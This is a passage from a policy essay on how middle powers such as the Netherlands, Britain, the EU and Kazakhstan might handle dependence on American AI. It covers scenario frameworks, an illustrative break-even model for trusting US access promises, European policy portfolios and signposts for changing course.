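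Integration would rule out the middle-power treaty in its present form, since a country can't rely on American AI while restricting imports of it. The draft State Department letter on Pax Silica, if Washington adopted it, might also stop members from joining the treaty. An ally could still fund verification research, offer neutral sites for inspections and urge Washington to continue the dialogue with China.

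## Which course does best when the future is uncertain?

How much an ally would gain from joining the American effort depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best systems stay ahead of the alternatives (the frontier premium). Nobody can forecast either well. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) combines the two factors to describe four possible worlds.

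| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

### Four possible worlds

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. Huge amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, and the laboratories learn to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's output. The US keeps its lead in chips, the gap with China grows, and Washington has the means and the motive to keep the best systems at home. Allies may lobby for tiered access, especially for government agencies, but Winter-Levy and colleagues expect the public to lose access to the most powerful models. They think the best option for some middle powers is to hold a position in the supply chain, or create some other mutual dependence,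 that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

Tiered Access combines a large premium with slower progress. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes how different countries could get versions of the same American system that differ in performance, tools and updates. Trusted allies would gain most, and they would need contracts that specify which version they get. An independent project would make more sense here than in the other worlds, because slower progress gives a follower time to catch up and the large premium rewards the effort.

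In Transform or Die, capable AI improves quickly and almost everyone gets it. A guarantee of access to the best models is worth little when anyone can download one nearly as good. The countries that reorganise their firms and public services fastest do best, provided they have enough compute to run the models and can defend themselves against attackers who have downloaded the same ones.

Adopt for Advantage is a milder version of this. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, agrees with Von Thun that a model nearly as good as the best is good enough for most uses. Countries with good managers and flexible regulators would do well, and making large political concessions for a deal with Washington would mostly waste their assets.

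The four worlds are probably not equally likely. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that if progress depends on enormous amounts of compute, it may be fast and favour the leader. Chokepoint World would then be more likely than Transform or Die. The world may also move from one scenario to another.

They conclude that leverage at a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. Elsewhere they advise governments to keep their options open, but not to wait for certainty. Their examples are Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in infrastructure for electric cars in the 2010s. Both investments paid off, but the Europa rocket and the Gaia-X cloud did not, so the examples show only that a large early investment can be right.

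### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how much a government would have to trust the leading nation before integration became the better choice. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The scale runs from 0, where people lose control of AI and every country loses everything, to 1, the best future the country could hope for. The model uses four quantities:

- s is the value of integrating if the leading nation keeps its promise.
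- r is the value of integrating if it breaks the promise.
- h is the value of staying out with a hedge, such as open-weight models and the chips to run them.
- k is the chance that the leading nation keeps its promise.

Suppose that alignment succeeds with probability a whether or not the country joins. Integration is then worth a(ks + (1 − k)r), and staying out is worth ah. The a cancels, so integration wins when

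k > (h − r)/(s − r)

With s = 0.8, h = 0.4 and r = 0.2, the threshold is one third. So it could make sense for a country to join even if it thought the US would probably break its word. If the country keeps enough leverage to raise r to 0.3, the threshold falls to one fifth.

Integration looks worse if it speeds up the race and so makes alignment less likely. If it cuts the probability of alignment from 0.6 to 0.5, the country should multiply h by 0.6/0.5 before comparing, which raises the threshold from 33 to 47 per cent. If the probability fell below 0.3, integration would not be worthwhile even if the promise were perfectly reliable. But integration might also make alignment more likely, for instance by giving the US a large enough lead to test its systems for longer. If the probability rose to 0.65, the threshold would fall to 28 per cent.

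No single ally is likely to change the odds by ten percentage points, but a group might. Suppose ten allies each lower the odds by one point when they join, and each puts k at 40 per cent. The first to join gets 0.26 instead of 0.24, so joining looks sensible, as it does for each of the others in turn. But once all ten have joined, each gets only 0.22, less than the 0.24 each would have had if they had all stayed out. Allies that worry about the race should therefore negotiate limits on it together before any of them signs.

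### Joining with a hedge

So far the extra leverage has been free. Suppose instead that a country joins and keeps a hedge that costs it 0.05 whatever happens. It gets 0.75 if the US keeps its promise and, after paying for the hedge, 0.3 if the US doesn't. With the odds of alignment again the same for every course, the values are:

| Chance that the US keeps its promise | Stay out with a hedge | Join and keep a hedge | Join fully |
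|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Staying out is best if k is below 22 per cent, joining with a hedge is best if k is between 22 and 67 per cent, and joining without one is best if k is higher. That middle range is wide, and few governments could be confident that k falls outside it for a US promise that has to last decades.

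The hedge could lower k if Washington saw it as disloyal. At even odds, the hedge is still worthwhile if it lowers k by five points, but not if it lowers k by ten. A hedge that gave the middle power leverage over the US, such as control of a scarce component, could instead raise k.

The frontier premium affects h, the value of staying out. In a world like Adopt for Advantage, h might be 0.7, and full integration would be justified only if the US were at least 83 per cent reliable. In Chokepoint World, h might be only 0.25, and 8 per cent would be enough. Unfortunately, the US's reliability, k, is probably also lowest in Chokepoint World, because a US that far ahead would need its allies least. A country is therefore likely to have the least reason to trust the US's promise in the world where it most wants that promise.

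The model leaves out a lot. It treats the promise as either kept or broken, but a government can keep the easy parts and break the rest. It lets the country decide only once, although a country that joins for three years learns something about k. It also puts income, security and self-government on one scale, and voters may refuse to give up one for any amount of another. It assigns failed alignment a value of zero for every country, so it can't represent an accident that harms some countries more than others.

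### How the answer differs by country

The Netherlands has the best case for a bargain of its own. ASML gives it an unusually high r, because the US would still need Dutch machines after breaking its word. With about 18 million people, it would also need only one twenty-fifth of the capacity that the whole EU would need for the same access per head. But if it accepts American export controls, it risks retaliation from Beijing, as RUSI warned in October 2026. In return for its cooperation, a Dutch government should therefore ask for help if China retaliates, as well as AI access. It also needs written support from its EU partners before the talks begin.

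Britain's main asset is trust built over decades, which should raise k, but that trust seems to be losing value. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that shared values and security interests are no longer enough to secure access. In June, Europinion, an opinion site, complained that Britain was still waiting for Mythos while France, Germany and Italy had begun to receive it. Some British organisations already had the model, however. ECFR sees the special relationship eroding as Washington uses its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

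Leicht argues in *Forging a Pax Silica* that mutual dependence is more reliable than common values when politics is volatile. For Britain, this means becoming harder to replace, for example through its intelligence work and the AI Security Institute's testing. Britain could also lead other middle powers, but that role may conflict with staying close to Washington. In autumn 2026, Norway and Finland led 20 countries and the EU in calling for measures to control frontier models, and Britain did not sign. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still argues that Britain could coordinate middle powers, and notes that it will hold the G20 presidency in 2027.

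The EU is big enough to do reasonably well outside a deal, and its size also helps it inside one, so size raises both h and r. If h is 0.5 and r is 0.3, the threshold for joining rises from 33 to 40 per cent, so the EU can reasonably refuse terms that the Netherlands alone should accept. The EU has also shown that it can use its size. When President Trump threatened Greenland and promised tariffs on any country that resisted, European leaders prepared trade counter-measures. According to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*, the threat of these counter-measures and a fierce reaction from financial markets led him to settle for a security pact.

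A threat to a member's territory would unite Europeans faster than being given a weaker version of a chatbot, though. The wider response to Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's appeal for middle-power coalitions has been patchy, according to the same article. The EU is also slow. It announced the gigafactories 22 months before the latest deadline for bids. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows 45-fold in that time. The EU's approach therefore suits scenarios in which AI progresses slowly. If progress is faster, the EU would need to agree on its responses beforehand and let somebody trigger them without another summit.

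A state with neither a chokepoint nor scale has a low r, but its h is low too. If r is 0.1 and h is 0.3, the threshold is 29 per cent, slightly below that of the average ally in the first example, so weakness alone is no reason to stay out. But a weak state has little influence on k, and nobody may offer it a deal. It should avoid exclusive commitments, spend its money on adoption, and join a bloc whose members have more to bargain with.

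Kazakhstan is poorer than the countries this debate is mainly about, but it shows how far a small state can get by dealing with both sides. Its AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and to Shanghai three weeks later to make the country a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan has a data-centre deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion, and attracted a record $2.8 billion of Chinese investment in 2025. Its minerals and cheap electricity help. But the US State Department has since said that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica "while substantively engaging" in rival initiatives, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. If Washington enforces this, Kazakhstan will have to choose, and so will richer countries that hoped to deal with both sides more discreetly.

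### Three portfolios

Three plans from 2026 try to avoid betting on a single future. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) started with more than forty policies for Europe and asked its evaluators how each would do in five scenarios:

- In Plateau, progress slows and open models catch up.
- In Big AI, a few companies dominate.
- In Arms Race, rivalry between the US and China overrides safety.
- In Diplomacy, an accident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate.
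- In Takeoff, AI automates its own development.

CFG wants six of the twenty surviving policies adopted at once: a unified capital market, government AI experts paid close to industry rates, zones where data centres get permits quickly, AI-powered cyber defence, research on making models harder to misuse, and basic safety science.

*AI Preparedness* is the broadest of the plans, but its robustness rests on the evaluators' judgement. CFG also warns governments against picking only the policies they like, because the parts depend on each other and partial implementation may not bring partial results. A plan that works only as a whole is fragile, because one missed step can undermine it. If each of the six urgent steps had an 80 per cent chance of being carried out, and the chances were independent, all six would be carried out about a quarter of the time. CFG rates the political tractability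 of the first, the capital market, as low. But CFG's warning seems too strong for several of the six, since better cyber defence, for example, would protect hospitals even if Europe never harmonised its insolvency law.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by independent experts, makes guaranteed access to frontier AI its central aim. It covers both foreign and European systems but concentrates on foreign ones because a successful European project would cost so much. This makes it the plan closest to integration. Its other priorities include economic strength and protection against AI-related shocks. It deliberately leaves out how to speed up adoption and how to distribute the gains, though it calls both urgent. A government that followed only this plan could secure access and still benefit little, because its firms used the models badly or the suppliers kept most of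 the gains.

Giambertoni approaches the question from the American side. She considers four futures, which differ in whether general or specialised AI earns most of the money and in how open advanced models become. She finds that lithography and compatible testing and standards are the only areas where transatlantic cooperation is likely to be worthwhile in all four. Three other kinds of cooperation should wait for evidence about which future is arriving.

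All three plans leave room for foreign AI. CFG and Giambertoni both value testing expertise and ASML, but they value ASML for different reasons. Giambertoni wants lithography to be resilient so that the supply never stops, while CFG wants Europe to have semiconductor leverage, which depends on the possibility that the supply could stop. A European government can accept American help to strengthen ASML's supply chain, but it should check that the help doesn't also make it easier for Washington to take control of the supply.

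The two plans differ most on a European frontier project. CFG's plan includes a CERN for AI with enough compute to train sovereign models, whereas *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* treats domestic frontier AI as the secondary route. A large publicly owned data centre could serve both plans by running open models and safety research at first, then taking on a frontier training run if access deteriorated.

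### What to do first

Governments should start with steps that are easy to reverse and useful however the future turns out. These include hiring experts, letting officials and firms use good models, improving cyber defence, and testing a fallback open-weight model on real work. Governments can take these steps without a deal, and each would improve any deal they later make.

Access agreements should come next, and probably soon. In *The Delhi Gap*, Leicht thinks the current buyer's market could end quickly. Developers have been keen to find customers and sites for their next data centres, but capacity to run models will become scarce as people find more uses for them. Countries that reject deals now could later have to settle for second-best chips and unreliable suppliers. The US is under time pressure too, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, because it has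 a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads. Both can be right at the moment, so this is a good time to negotiate. A first agreement might run for three to five years and include terms discussed earlier, such as same-day access, reserved capacity, and stated conditions for suspension.

Forethought suggests that countries also adopt American AI widely, so that the companies would lose more by cutting them off. But the countries would lose more too, so the fallback has to work before ministries and hospitals come to depend on the American system.

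While the first agreements are in force, countries with chokepoints should strengthen them and agree with a few partners on how to share the cost of retaliation. They should also use this leverage soon because, as Leicht told Reed, the US would have an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut its partners out.

A government should leave decisions that are hard to undo until last. These include giving up all independent development in exchange for membership of a joint project, spending hundreds of billions on a rival project, and imposing sanctions to stop the race. The government should prepare for all three, for example by reserving sites or drafting a treaty, but commit only when the evidence favours one.

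### Signs that should change the course

| Sign | What a middle power should do |
|---|---|
| The best open models fall more than a year behind | Offer more for guaranteed access, and speed up joint work on an alternative |
| The lag shrinks to two or three months | Refuse costly concessions and spend the money on adoption |
| General AI providers earn much higher margins than specialised ones | Seek equity or price caps, and support competition between suppliers |
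| Specialised providers earn the higher margins | Invest in industrial AI and keep control of the data |
| Washington cuts off foreigners but not Americans | Move critical services to the fallback, and suspend new commitments |
| Washington makes exclusive membership a condition of access | Negotiate as a group before signing |
| Evaluators report that a developer is losing control of its systems | Suspend contributions and press for a verified halt |
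| The US and China agree on limits to training | Offer inspectors, supply-chain records and neutral sites |

Giambertoni recommends watching the lag and the margins. Estimates of the lag differ. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, China's models, most of which are open, perform about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI found a lag of three or four months for the models behind the frontier, and the difference may come from the choice of models and tests. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. A government could therefore reasonably act as if the premium were small for office work and large for cyber defence.

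China's lag could also grow without any change in Chinese talent or effort. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months, but estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work so closely. With task length doubling every four months, Chinese models would then handle tasks a tenth as long as American models can, down from about a third. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest, has urged the US to stop distillation and enforce chip controls, and thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A middle power that relies on Chinese open models should therefore treat new American measures against distillation as an early warning of a wider gap, which benchmarks would show only much later.

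If American laboratories released their models more slowly, anyone who watches only the public ones could misjudge the American lead over China. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if they tested new models for another six months before releasing them. Chinese developers would have fewer recent models to learn from, so the true gap would probably hold or even widen. But an ally might see the gap shrink between the models on sale, while American laboratories, and perhaps agencies, used systems it had never heard of. An ally with evaluators inside the companies would be more likely to notice this. One without them should ask in any access agreement to be told, at least in confidence, how far the models in internal use are ahead of those it can buy.
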